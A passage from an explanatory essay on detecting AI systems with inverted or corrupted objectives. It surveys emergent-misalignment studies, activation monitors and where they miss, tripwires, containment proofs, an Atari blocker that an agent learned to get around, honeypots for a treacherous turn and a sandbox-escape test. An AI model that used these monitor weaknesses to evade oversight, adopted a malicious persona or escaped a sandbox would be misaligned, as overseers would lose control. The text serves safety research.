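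Outputs alone are enough to detect a difference this large. Wald's method would need fewer than 50 replies on average to distinguish a model with a rate of 16.67 per cent from one with 0.42 per cent. But Betley's team chose the questions because they draw out misaligned answers, so this is another case of deliberately sampling the right situations. Ordinary customers might rarely ask such questions.

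*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, perhaps partly because the graders set absurd replies aside as incoherent.

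One of their experiments comes close to a sign flip in part of an objective. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini separately with two graders, one that rewarded accurate answers and one that rewarded inaccurate answers. Each run covered a single subject, either insecure code or advice on health, law or car maintenance. In many runs, rewarding inaccuracy on one subject made the model malicious in general. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training.

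The partial inversion in the table was hard to find because it was confined to 1 per cent of situations. If reversing the reward on one subject makes a model malicious on many others, developers are more likely to notice the fault.

Misalignment doesn't always spread beyond the subject of the incorrect data, though. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of 6,000 correct and incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but the coding data had to be 75 per cent insecure. A contractor's batch of reversed labels might make up 1 per cent of the data for a whole model. Based on these results, the outputs would probably show no misalignment outside the affected subject at that level.

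### A feature that rises before the behaviour

Wang and colleagues found that the internal activity changed at much lower levels of bad data. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations in GPT-4o's middle layer to get a dictionary of 2.1 million features. Then they ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They tested which of the top 1,000 influenced the misaligned answers and narrowed them to ten.

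Of the ten features, the most influential responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so it was named the "toxic persona" feature. Among the models examined, increases in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

In the mixture experiments, this feature's activation rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the data (300 of 6,000 examples) was bad. The models trained on these mixtures still scored 0 per cent on the misalignment questions. The same feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems and also scored 0 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that features like this could serve as an early-warning system.

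The warning is early in the sense that the feature responded to a smaller proportion of bad data than the questions did. Each mixture was a separate training run, so the results don't show whether the feature would also rise earlier in time as a single model gradually went wrong. It is also unclear whether an alarm on the 5 per cent model would be correct. A developer would want to know that its training data was faulty, but the model itself had done nothing wrong on the available test.

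Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy because they knew which behaviour they were looking for, had questions that drew it out, and used fine-tuning short enough for a dictionary built on the original model to remain useful. When they ranked features without the 44 questions, using only activations on the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones still came in the top 100. But to find out which of the 100 mattered, they would have needed to know what misbehaviour to test for. In the four open models Vetter and colleagues studied, the features that rose most were also not the ones with the strongest influence on behaviour.

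Emergent misalignment does not depend entirely on any fixed set of features. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) cut it by up to 95 per cent by penalising a fixed set of features during training, but it returned with longer training, apparently through other features. An alarm that monitored only the original set might have missed its return.

### Monitoring seven traits during training

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built something closer to a working detector. It monitors seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions telling the model to show it and five telling it to do the opposite, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. They used the difference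 between the two groups' average activations as the direction for that trait.

Every ten training steps, the monitor ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations. For each of seven traits, it computed a weighted sum of these averages and subtracted the sum's value at the start of training. The seven differences showed how the model had drifted. A random forest, a standard statistical method, used them to predict the percentage of misaligned answers the model would give, and the monitor flagged the model if the prediction exceeded 6 per cent.

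Nghiem and colleagues set up the monitor using four training datasets, three linked to emergent misalignment and one of harmless mathematics problems. They tested it on three new datasets and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This gave 468 *checkpoints*, or snapshots of a model during training. Of these, 217 were dangerous, meaning more than 6 per cent of their answers were misaligned. The monitor missed four of the dangerous checkpoints and raised five false alarms on the other 251.

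The table compares it with simpler monitors on the same checkpoints.

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| The main direction of drift only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| A single "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the drift in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| A small sparse autoencoder (256 features) | 31.8% | 19.9% |
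| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Training loss did worst of these because a model can fit bad data very well, just as the reward kept rising all night in the chatbot story. The choice of traits also mattered. The monitor missed 36.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints with seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, and 43.9 per cent with seven random directions. The sparse autoencoder's poor result doesn't contradict the findings of Wang and colleagues, who used a dictionary thousands of times larger and mostly compared finished models.

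Nghiem and colleagues tested whether a monitor of this kind simply reacts to any large change in the model. They used a dataset about extreme sports that pairs each dangerous piece of advice with a safe answer to the same question, and fine-tuned one copy of each model on the dangerous answers and another on the safe ones. The safe training also changed the models a lot, in Llama's case 72 per cent as much as the dangerous training did. But the monitor's predicted rate of misalignment for the safe copy was only 21 per cent of its prediction for the dangerous one. Across all these runs, the monitor missed 6.2 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9 per cent of safe ones.

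The monitor gave little advance warning, however. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the answers crossed the 6 per cent line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Running the monitor takes fewer resources than questioning the model. Once developers have set it up, they can check a model every few minutes and question it only at the checkpoints the monitor flags. It would make a good first stage for a tripwire during training, where a delay of one checkpoint does no harm.

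The figures hold only for models and training like those used to set up the monitor. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it unchanged to a larger model, Qwen 14B, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it with data from that model reduced the misses to 16.4 per cent. The monitor also missed about 22 per cent when they updated all of a model's weights instead of training small add-on modules, as they had with the original models. It failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, and refitting did not fix this. The monitor measures drift from a starting point, so it needs a model that is aligned at the start, as would Bostrom's detector for changes in an AI's values.

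The calibration data also had to include examples of danger. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the three harmful-advice datasets from an enlarged calibration set, misses rose to 7.6 per cent. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, most of the models had few dangerous examples left, and misses rose to 68 per cent. Developers who want to detect an inverted objective start with few dangerous examples, unless emergent misalignment is similar enough to an inverted objective to supply them.

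### Is a malicious persona an inverted objective?

Emergent misalignment is usually explained as a kind of role-play. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains, from its pretraining text. When fine-tuning rewards bad advice, the model can fit the data most quickly by playing a character who would give it, and it then takes on that character's other habits. Wang and colleagues found support for this in o3-mini, whose written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona after the model was trained on wrong answers.

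Vetter and colleagues looked for the source of these characters. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated each of 23 features that could bring about misalignment. The results included stories about scheming villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' training data is secret, so these documents only indicate the kind of text that may have shaped the features.

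Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the models on documents found this way, lightly cleaned up and recast as replies to prompts. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58 per cent, in a run where about a third of the answers were incoherent. They also had a language model write new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents. Training on these pairs raised the rate to as much as 10.83 per cent, with few incoherent answers. Pairs inspired by random documents had a weaker effect. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the model's role as assistant rather than create a new one. They could not tell whether the pairs had a stronger effect than the original documents because of their question-and-answer format or their machine-written style.

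Fictional villains usually want power, money or revenge. A system that minimises its developers' U instead aims for the outcome they ranked last, and it would refuse power that didn't help bring that outcome about. In the invented worlds of the previous section, this system would choose torment, while a villain might settle for ruling the world as it is now.

The measured behaviour looks more like the villain's. Even the worst of Vetter's models gave acceptable or incoherent answers to about two-thirds of the questions designed to elicit bad ones, whereas the reversed GPT-2 wrote nothing but obscenity. The sequential test would distinguish the two cases, because a model that chose as an inverted model would 35 per cent of the time, and normally otherwise, would still agree with people on 56 per cent of comparisons, compared with 30 per cent for a fully inverted one.

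The misbehaviour is also uneven. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. An inverted objective should reverse everything the developers rewarded, including accuracy. After 35 training steps on correct code, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1 per cent of the time. This quick recovery is only limited evidence that the model was playing a role it could drop, because developers could presumably also retrain a reversed GPT-2 once they had fixed the sign.

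Other evidence suggests that a model could develop an inverted objective. One of the ten influential features responds to sarcastic descriptions of what not to do, the reverse of common sense. o3-mini also named an "AntiGPT" persona in its reasoning. A model that has learned both what a good assistant does and the idea of doing the opposite has the parts it needs for an inverted objective. If it played the opposite of an assistant consistently and skillfully over long tasks, it would matter little to anyone affected whether it had the goal or was only playing a part.

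None of these studies trained a capable system on the negation of its whole reward, so it is uncertain whether the monitors would detect one. They might not, because a system that minimises U still has to estimate U accurately, which requires the same concepts of harm, honesty and happiness that a healthy system uses. The two systems could have nearly identical activations while they read a request and score the possible replies, and differ only in the last step, where one picks the highest score and the other the lowest. A probe for sarcasm or villainy might find nothing, since the system wouldn't be imitating anyone. A more promising probe would estimate how good the system expects its chosen action to be, and flag the system if it regularly chose actions it rated worse than the alternatives. Even this would fail if the error had changed the system's idea of what is good, as in the near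 miss where an AI fills the world with minds that it wrongly takes to be happy.

With current training methods, developers have the sound starting point that Nghiem's monitor needs. A sign flip in the reward or preference labels takes effect only after the model has learned from ordinary text, so developers can save a copy before reward or preference training begins and measure drift against it. Healthy training also moves a model far from that copy, so they would need earlier runs to learn what normal drift looks like, and some runs with the reward deliberately reversed to set a threshold for abnormal drift. The reversed runs would take little compute on small models, but the failure on Qwen 14B suggests that a threshold set on small models may not work on a large one.

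## Recognising the approach to a catastrophic state

The methods so far look for a fault in the AI system itself, in its replies or its internal activity. A tripwire can instead monitor the world in which the system acts, and halt the system when that world comes too close to a catastrophic state. Developers then don't need to know the cause, because a flipped sign, a near miss, a mistake by a system with a good objective and bad luck would all trigger it. But they do need to know in advance which states are catastrophic and what tends to come before them.

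### Precursors and the point of no return

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that is boiling water when its owner asks it to fetch a parcel from the porch. Suppose the catastrophic state is a house fire. Turning on a stove and fetching a parcel are each safe, so a monitor that judged each action separately would allow both. The danger comes from leaving the lit stove unattended, and it grows with time. The safety rule in the example is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

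A *precursor* is a measurable state that tends to come before the catastrophic one. A good precursor occurs on every route to the catastrophe and seldom anywhere else. An unattended stove is an imperfect precursor to a house fire, because a faulty toaster can also start one and stoves are often left unattended without causing a fire.

The *point of no return* is the last moment at which a halt can still prevent the catastrophic state. It depends on how long the halt takes as well as on the danger. If the robot can switch off the stove remotely, a warning a few seconds before the pan ignites is enough, but if it has to walk back from the porch, the point of no return comes earlier.

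### A worked example

Suppose a number from 0 to 10 describes how close the world is to disaster. The task is done and the run ends at 0, and the catastrophe happens at 10. Once the number reaches 8, nobody can stop it from reaching 10. A process with no objective starts at 2 and moves up or down by one at every step, with equal chance.

Because moves up and down are equally likely, the average position over many runs stays at 2. If every run ends at either 0 or some higher state k, that average equals k times the share of runs that end at k, so the share is 2/k. Without a tripwire, k is 8, so 25 per cent of runs reach state 8.

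If a halt takes two steps to work, the process can climb two states in the meantime. The alarm therefore has to be set at 5, so that a halted run can reach 7 at most. With the alarm at 6, a quarter of the runs that trip it would climb to 8 before the halt took effect. The process reaches 5, and so trips the alarm, in 40 per cent of runs. By the same reasoning, 5 in 8 of those would have reached 8 without the halt. The other 3 in 8 are false alarms, because those runs would have drifted back and finished the task.

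If halting a run takes four steps, the alarm has to be set at 3 to stop the run before it reaches the catastrophic state at 8. At that setting, 67 per cent of runs trigger the alarm, but only 3 in 8 of those would have reached the catastrophic state.

| Steps a halt takes | Alarm at state | Runs that trip it | Of those, would have reached 8 | Share of all runs halted needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
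| 0 | 7 | 29% | 7 in 8 | 4% |
| 2 | 5 | 40% | 5 in 8 | 15% |
| 4 | 3 | 67% | 3 in 8 | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 2 in 8 | 75% |

Each of these settings stops every run that would have reached 8. A slower halt causes more false alarms, and one that takes five steps forces the developers to stop every run at the start. An unreliable sensor also causes more false alarms. If its reading can be one state too low, a two-step halt needs its alarm at 4, which half of all runs trigger.

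The same alarm works on a system with an inverted objective. If that system climbs one state at every step, it trips the alarm at state 5 after three steps and stops at state 7. But 40 per cent of the drifting runs also trip the alarm, so the alarm alone is weak evidence that the objective is bad, and developers would have to investigate after the halt.

### What a halt can enforce

The alarm at 5 enforces a rule about the run, but there are rules that no device of this kind can enforce. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that see each step a program is about to take and can only allow it or end the run. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. Once part of a run has broken the rule, no later step can make up for it. Every violation must show after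 a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions *safety properties*, and each one requires that some bad thing never happens.

In one of Schneider's examples, a program must never send a message after reading a file. To enforce this, a monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot guarantee that a customer who pays will be served, because halting the program does not provide the service. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce more policies.

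A rule can have the right form and still be unenforceable. Schneider considers the rule that no user may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. The monitor can stop the program, but time keeps passing and the user is still waiting. "Never reach state 10" fails for the same reason, because the process keeps moving from 8 after the halt. Developers have to enforce a stricter rule, such as never going above 7. Schneider notes that a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but may forbid harmless runs, and in the extreme case forbids everything. The false alarms in the table result from that strictness, and the five-step halt is the extreme case.

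Halting an AI system can itself cause a catastrophe. If the system controls a reactor's cooling, halting it may stop the cooling. The developers then need a backup controller, and its startup time counts as part of the time needed for the halt.

Schneider's conditions also show why the world is easier to monitor than the objective. A monitor can check whether the number has reached 5 by watching the current run, but one run can't settle whether an objective is inverted, because that depends on what the system would do in other situations. For a similar reason, Schneider says that no such monitor can exactly enforce a rule against leaking information, since whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what it would have done if the secret had been different.

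### The argument that harm is undecidable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will harm people. They rely on the *halting problem*. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever.

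1. Suppose a perfect checker exists. Given any program R and input D, Harm(R, D) always returns an answer: TRUE if running R on D would harm people, and FALSE if it would not.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I inside the computer, where T can't affect anyone, and then performs an action that harms people.
3. HaltHarm gets to the harmful action only if T finishes. It therefore harms people if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
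4. Asking the checker about HaltHarm would reveal whether T finishes. Since T and I can be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So the perfect checker can't exist.

For example, T could search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture in arithmetic and stop only if it finds one. To judge HaltHarm correctly, the checker would have to settle the conjecture.

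Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no containment algorithm can, in every case, stop such a machine when it would do harm and let it act otherwise.

The mathematics is simple, and most of the dispute is about its implications. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs, which developers don't run. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) accepts that the general problem is undecidable but argues that systems built from proven parts can keep a guaranteed property. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, says the argument doesn't rule out practical safety work. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox,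 2024) disputes the original paper's use of Rice's theorem, a general result about undecidable properties of programs, but the four steps above don't depend on that theorem.

A tripwire also has to do much less than the perfect checker that the proof rules out. The perfect checker must classify every program correctly, whether harmful or safe, while a cautious monitor only has to avoid missing harm and can halt anything it is unable to clear. It could refuse every program that contains the harmful action. It would then be wrong about HaltHarm whenever T runs forever, but it would never let the harm through. A monitor that works during the run can do better, because it can let T run and halt the program if it reaches the harmful action, without having to predict whether T will finish. Similarly, the alarm at 5 doesn't depend on knowing which runs would have reached 8.

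Alfonseca and colleagues partly concede this, allowing that approximate solutions may exist with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". A cautious monitor can make all its errors false alarms. They would presumably reply that such a monitor might halt the AI so often as to make it useless, and they do warn that the most secure containment could have that effect.

The reply is weaker when no single action can be identified as the harmful one. HaltHarm has one labelled step that does the damage, but a real system can cause harm through a series of ordinary steps, as with the stove. The monitor then has to halt the system at a precursor to the harm and accept the false alarms. The proof shows only that no monitor can be exactly right about every program, though *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites it to support the claim that monitoring "cannot reliably detect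 harm". Experiments are needed to measure how reliable a cautious monitor is and how many harmless runs it stops.

### Human intervention in Atari games

An early experiment relied on a person both to detect an approaching catastrophe and to stop it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an AI system to learn a task by trial and error without a single catastrophic error, even at the start of training. They defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

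Saunders and colleagues had a person watch each game, slowed down, for about four and a half hours. Whenever the system was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the move and substituted a safe one, and the system received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours at full speed. They set the Blocker's threshold low, accepting false alarms to avoid missing catastrophes.

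The systems caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game when they had no oversight. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues attached it to other systems, including one they had trained to seek the forbidden zone. This is direct evidence that a tripwire on states of the world can work whatever the system's objective, at least when the forbidden state is easy to recognise.

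Preventing deaths was harder in Road Runner, because dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which earned the system more points than moving on to the second. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the system found another, waiting in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and trained it again. Deaths then fell to one per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight, but did not reach the goal of zero.

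The researchers also tried penalising catastrophic moves without blocking them. The Pong system learned to avoid the forbidden zone most of the time, but then partly lost what it had learned and entered the zone again. Even after it had mastered the game, its estimated chance of making a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and 30 per cent, so they could never switch off the monitor.

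The main obstacle was the human time required. This equals the time a person needs for each observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The figure of 166 was low because an untrained system makes mistakes constantly. Collecting examples from a safer system takes longer. If a system already avoided most catastrophes and attempted one in about 100,000 observations, the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

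All three catastrophes were also what Saunders and colleagues call "locally avoidable", meaning that a player can avert them at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game. They contrast this with losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

Later work keeps the idea of blocking but tries to use less human time. Most systems for training robots still rely on an operator to decide when to intervene. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives that decision to a second AI system, which learns alongside the robot. It keeps the person as a backup, whereas in the Atari experiments the person left once the Blocker was ready.

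### Predicting the approach

ProbGuard replaces the person watching with a chain like the one in the worked example, learned from records of past runs. Experts choose a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the recorded runs move from one state to another. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, so the estimated probability of the stove being on next is about 17 per cent. During a new run, ProbGuard calculates the chance that the run will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

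Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator on seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. The monitor gave some warning in all seven. They also ran it on safe drives from six scenarios to count false alarms. The table gives the results for the two collisions.

| Monitor intervenes when the chance of staying safe is below | Warning before first collision | Warning before second collision | False alarms on safe drives |
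|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.34 seconds | 12.57 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 1.76 seconds | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 23.87 seconds | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

As in the worked example, an earlier alarm means more needless halts. The only threshold without false alarms gives a third of a second of warning, which is too short for a person to take over and probably too short to stop a car. In one red-light scenario, the warning came 0.01 seconds before the violation, while a single calculation by the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds.

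The same researchers also tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini on household tasks. Without a monitor, it did something unsafe in 41 per cent of tasks and completed 59 per cent. When the monitor halted every run whose chance of staying safe fell below 90 per cent, unsafe outcomes dropped to 2.6 per cent, but the agent completed only 10 per cent of tasks. When the monitor warned the agent instead of halting it, the agent did something unsafe in 14 per cent of tasks and completed 48 per cent. A warning is the better option when the harm is as minor as broken crockery, but it is a poor safeguard against a catastrophic state because it relies on the agent to respond well.

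Each chain came from only 30 recorded runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the driving tests would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to put the estimated probability within ten percentage points of the true one, with 95 per cent confidence. An error of ten points hardly matters for a danger that arises in 40 per cent of tasks, but it is far too large for estimating a danger of one in a million. The driving version also treats a move between two states as impossible if it never occurred in the records, which is a problem because catastrophic states are the least likely to be recorded.

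Researchers can measure the point of no return more directly when they can repeat a run many times. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* with an AI agent that fixes bugs in real software. They rebuilt the exact state of the computer at many points along each of 47 failed runs and let the agent continue from each point many times. They took the share of continuations that succeeded as the agent's chance of success at that point. They put the point of no return at the earliest step from which they could be confident that this chance stayed below 15 per cent.

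The largest drop in the chance of success typically came 28 per cent of the way through a run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. The decisive step usually looked harmless, such as reading a file and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Only 6 per cent of decisive steps were edits to the code, so a monitor that checked only for bad edits would often have been too late. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over many steps, with no single step accounting for most of the loss.

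Shen and colleagues also asked four AI models to read each run and mark the first mistake. Of the 162 steps they marked, 43 came after the point of no return and only seven were the decisive step. The two newest models, both from the GPT-6 family, also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A tripwire built on such a model would raise some alarms too late and others on runs that would have succeeded.

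These failures were unfixed bugs, and the remedy was to start again. The measurement took an average of 331 continuations for each run, and nearly all of the later ones ended in failure. Nobody can locate the point of no return for a real catastrophe this way. Developers would need a simulation, and the accuracy of the result would be limited by the accuracy of the simulation.

Agents are slow to notice that a run will fail. In *BAGEN* (2026), models that went on to fail still predicted success more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of their budget, and changed their prediction sharply only in the last fifth. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that errors tend to come early, that agents don't recover from them, and that no later step looks unusual by itself. It recommends checking individual steps wherever this takes few resources, because monitoring only the final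 results can't reveal a problem until the run has failed.

A system also needs a working way to halt once it detects a problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Most contained evidence that would have stopped the run if anyone had used it. In a third of them, the fault was detected but the response never removed it.

An intervention can also make things worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that correcting an agent in the middle of a run rescues some failing runs but disrupts some good ones, and that even a perfect critic improved success by only about one to three percentage points. That result concerns task success, whereas a halt before a catastrophic state is meant to prevent the catastrophe and may be worth many ruined tasks, depending on how much harm each kind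 of error does.

### Catastrophes that nobody listed

All these monitors depend on someone having described the danger. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues assume that experts define the unsafe states. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if the developers have found every way to send one, including those buried deep in the program. The Road Runner system kept dying because its Blocker had no examples of deaths in the top right corner. Describing more catastrophes helps, but a precise description of the worst outcomes can itself be dangerous.

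Developers can depend less on the list by monitoring for irreversible actions, whatever they might lead to. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied AI agents that damage their own correct work when someone wrongly accuses them of a mistake. A gate that intercepted irreversible actions cut this damage by about 72 per cent. Many agents still made false confessions, but the gate kept most of them from acting on them. The gate needed only a list of destructive commands, not a description of the harm. It would not have stopped the household robot, though, because turning on a stove and leaving the kitchen are both reversible.

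Another approach is to list the states known to be safe and treat any other state as a warning. Saunders and colleagues suggest something similar, with a person returning to watch whenever the system approaches a part of the game it hasn't visited. They add that the program that calls the person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is almost as hard as blocking the catastrophes directly. In a game with a fixed number of rooms, the calls would become rarer as the system explored. But a system working in the open world meets unfamiliar situations every day, and nearly all of them are harmless. If each one triggers a halt, developers will be tempted to label more and more unfamiliar situations as safe.

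## Honeypots that test what a system wants

Developers can use a honeypot to test a system before anything dangerous starts to happen, whereas monitoring the world detects danger only once it has begun. They can also calculate how much the system's response reveals about its objective.

### How much one test can show

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, sorts a company's files. Its developers leave a folder of staff medical records unlocked and tell the agent not to open it. The agent doesn't need the records for its work. Say an agent with the intended objective opens the folder in 1 of 1,000 trials, because it misreads an instruction, and an agent with a bad objective opens it in 400. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the *likelihood ratio*, here 400. If the agent opens the folder, the developers should multiply the odds they gave a bad objective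 before the test by 400.

If the agent leaves the folder alone, the ratio is 600 ÷ 999, or about 0.6, so the odds of a bad objective fall by only 40 per cent. Refusing this bait is therefore weak evidence of a good objective, even though taking it is strong evidence of a bad one. More tempting bait would make refusals more informative. If a bad agent opened the folder 95 per cent of the time, a refusal would cut the odds to about a twentieth of their previous value.

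Suppose we divide the rate at which bad systems take the bait by the rate at which healthy systems do. This ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the healthy rate, because no system takes the bait more than 100 per cent of the time. If healthy systems take it in one trial out of five, the ratio is at most 5, even if bad systems always take it. Good bait is therefore something a healthy system would almost never touch, even by mistake.

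Developers also have to estimate both rates. They can estimate the healthy rate by running many trials on systems they trust. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a lapse would put that rate below about 1 in 1,000. They could estimate the other rate by offering the same bait to small models trained on a deliberately reversed reward, though here too the result might not carry over to a large model.

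### Planted flaws and the treacherous turn

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed bait of this kind as a defence against *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through a flaw in how its developers measure success. In the paper's running example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. The paper suggested planting plausible vulnerabilities that a system could exploit but wouldn't if its objective were correct. If the system exploited one, a monitor would alert the developers and stop the system at once.

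"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that such traps are unlikely to cure reward hacking but may reduce the risk, or at least help developers diagnose it. The paper also warns that a sufficiently capable system might see through the trap, avoid it, and go on doing harm in less obvious ways.

A planted flaw of this kind would not distinguish a flipped sign from a correct one. Suppose the flaw lets the chatbot from the first section write its own score. A chatbot that pursues a high score would exploit the flaw whether it had trained on correct scores or reversed ones. The developers would learn that it prioritizes the score over the work, but not whether its training scores were reversed.

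In 2020 David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, asked on LessWrong whether anyone was working on honeypots to detect a *treacherous turn*. This is Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI that behaved well while it was weak becomes strong enough to act against its developers. Such a honeypot has to make the system believe that this moment has come while the developers are still in control. It is much harder to build than a planted flaw in a reward, because the system has to want the bait and also believe it can get away with taking it.

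### Bait for an inverted objective

A password, like Bostrom's fake network port, would tempt a system with almost any bad objective. An AI that steals one may be ambitious or only careless. To find out whether its objective is inverted, developers have to offer something that only an inverted system would value.

The table shows how three kinds of system would respond to four offers if each acted openly on its objective.

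| Offer | Intended objective | Ambition unrelated to people | Inverted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access or credentials it has no right to | Declines | Takes it | Takes it |
| A chance to harm someone, with nothing to gain | Declines | Indifferent | Takes it |
| The same harm, at a small cost to the system | Declines | Declines | Takes it |
| A chance to help someone, with nothing to gain or lose | Takes it | Indifferent | Declines |

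The second offer separates malice from ambition imperfectly, because an indifferent system might accept it by chance. Making the system use some of its own computing time to harm the stranger removes this ambiguity. A paperclip maximiser then has a reason to decline, while a system that minimises U should still accept as long as it values the harm more than the computing time. The fourth offer is useful because it involves no harmful act. Repeatedly refusing to help, when helping takes no resources and the system has nothing else to do, would be very strange under any objective except an inverted one.

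A model playing a fictional villain, as in emergent misalignment, might also hurt a stranger without gaining anything. Developers could distinguish it from an inverted system by offering a choice between doing harm and gaining power, since a villain would usually take the power. The power would have to be something an inverted system couldn't use to do more harm, such as control of a sealed simulation with nobody in it.

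If only part of the objective is inverted, the bait has to test that part. Suppose a chatbot's reward has terms for helpfulness, honesty and avoiding harm, and an edit has flipped only the honesty term. The chatbot would help a stranger and refuse to hurt one, but it would tell a lie that benefits nobody. Developers therefore need at least one offer for each term, including chances to lie and to refuse help for no reason. Even a full set would not catch the near miss in which an AI fills the world with minds it wrongly believes are happy, because that AI is trying to help and would decline any offer it recognised as harmful.

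Developers can detect an inversion as blatant as GPT-2's without this sort of bait, because the model wrote obscenities in answer to innocent prompts. Bait is more useful for faults that ordinary work seldom exposes. In the earlier arithmetic, finding an inversion confined to 1 per cent of situations took about 180,000 random comparisons, whereas a well-chosen offer puts the system straight into one of those situations. Developers can also build bait into the objective with a decoy term, which the next section discusses.

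### Anthropic's Siren evaluation

The best-documented recent honeypot, Siren, offers access and credentials. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the results on 24 November 2026. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that developers often confine an AI agent to a *sandbox*, a walled-off workspace from which it can use only certain files, tools and network connections. Siren gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something outside that would help it finish.

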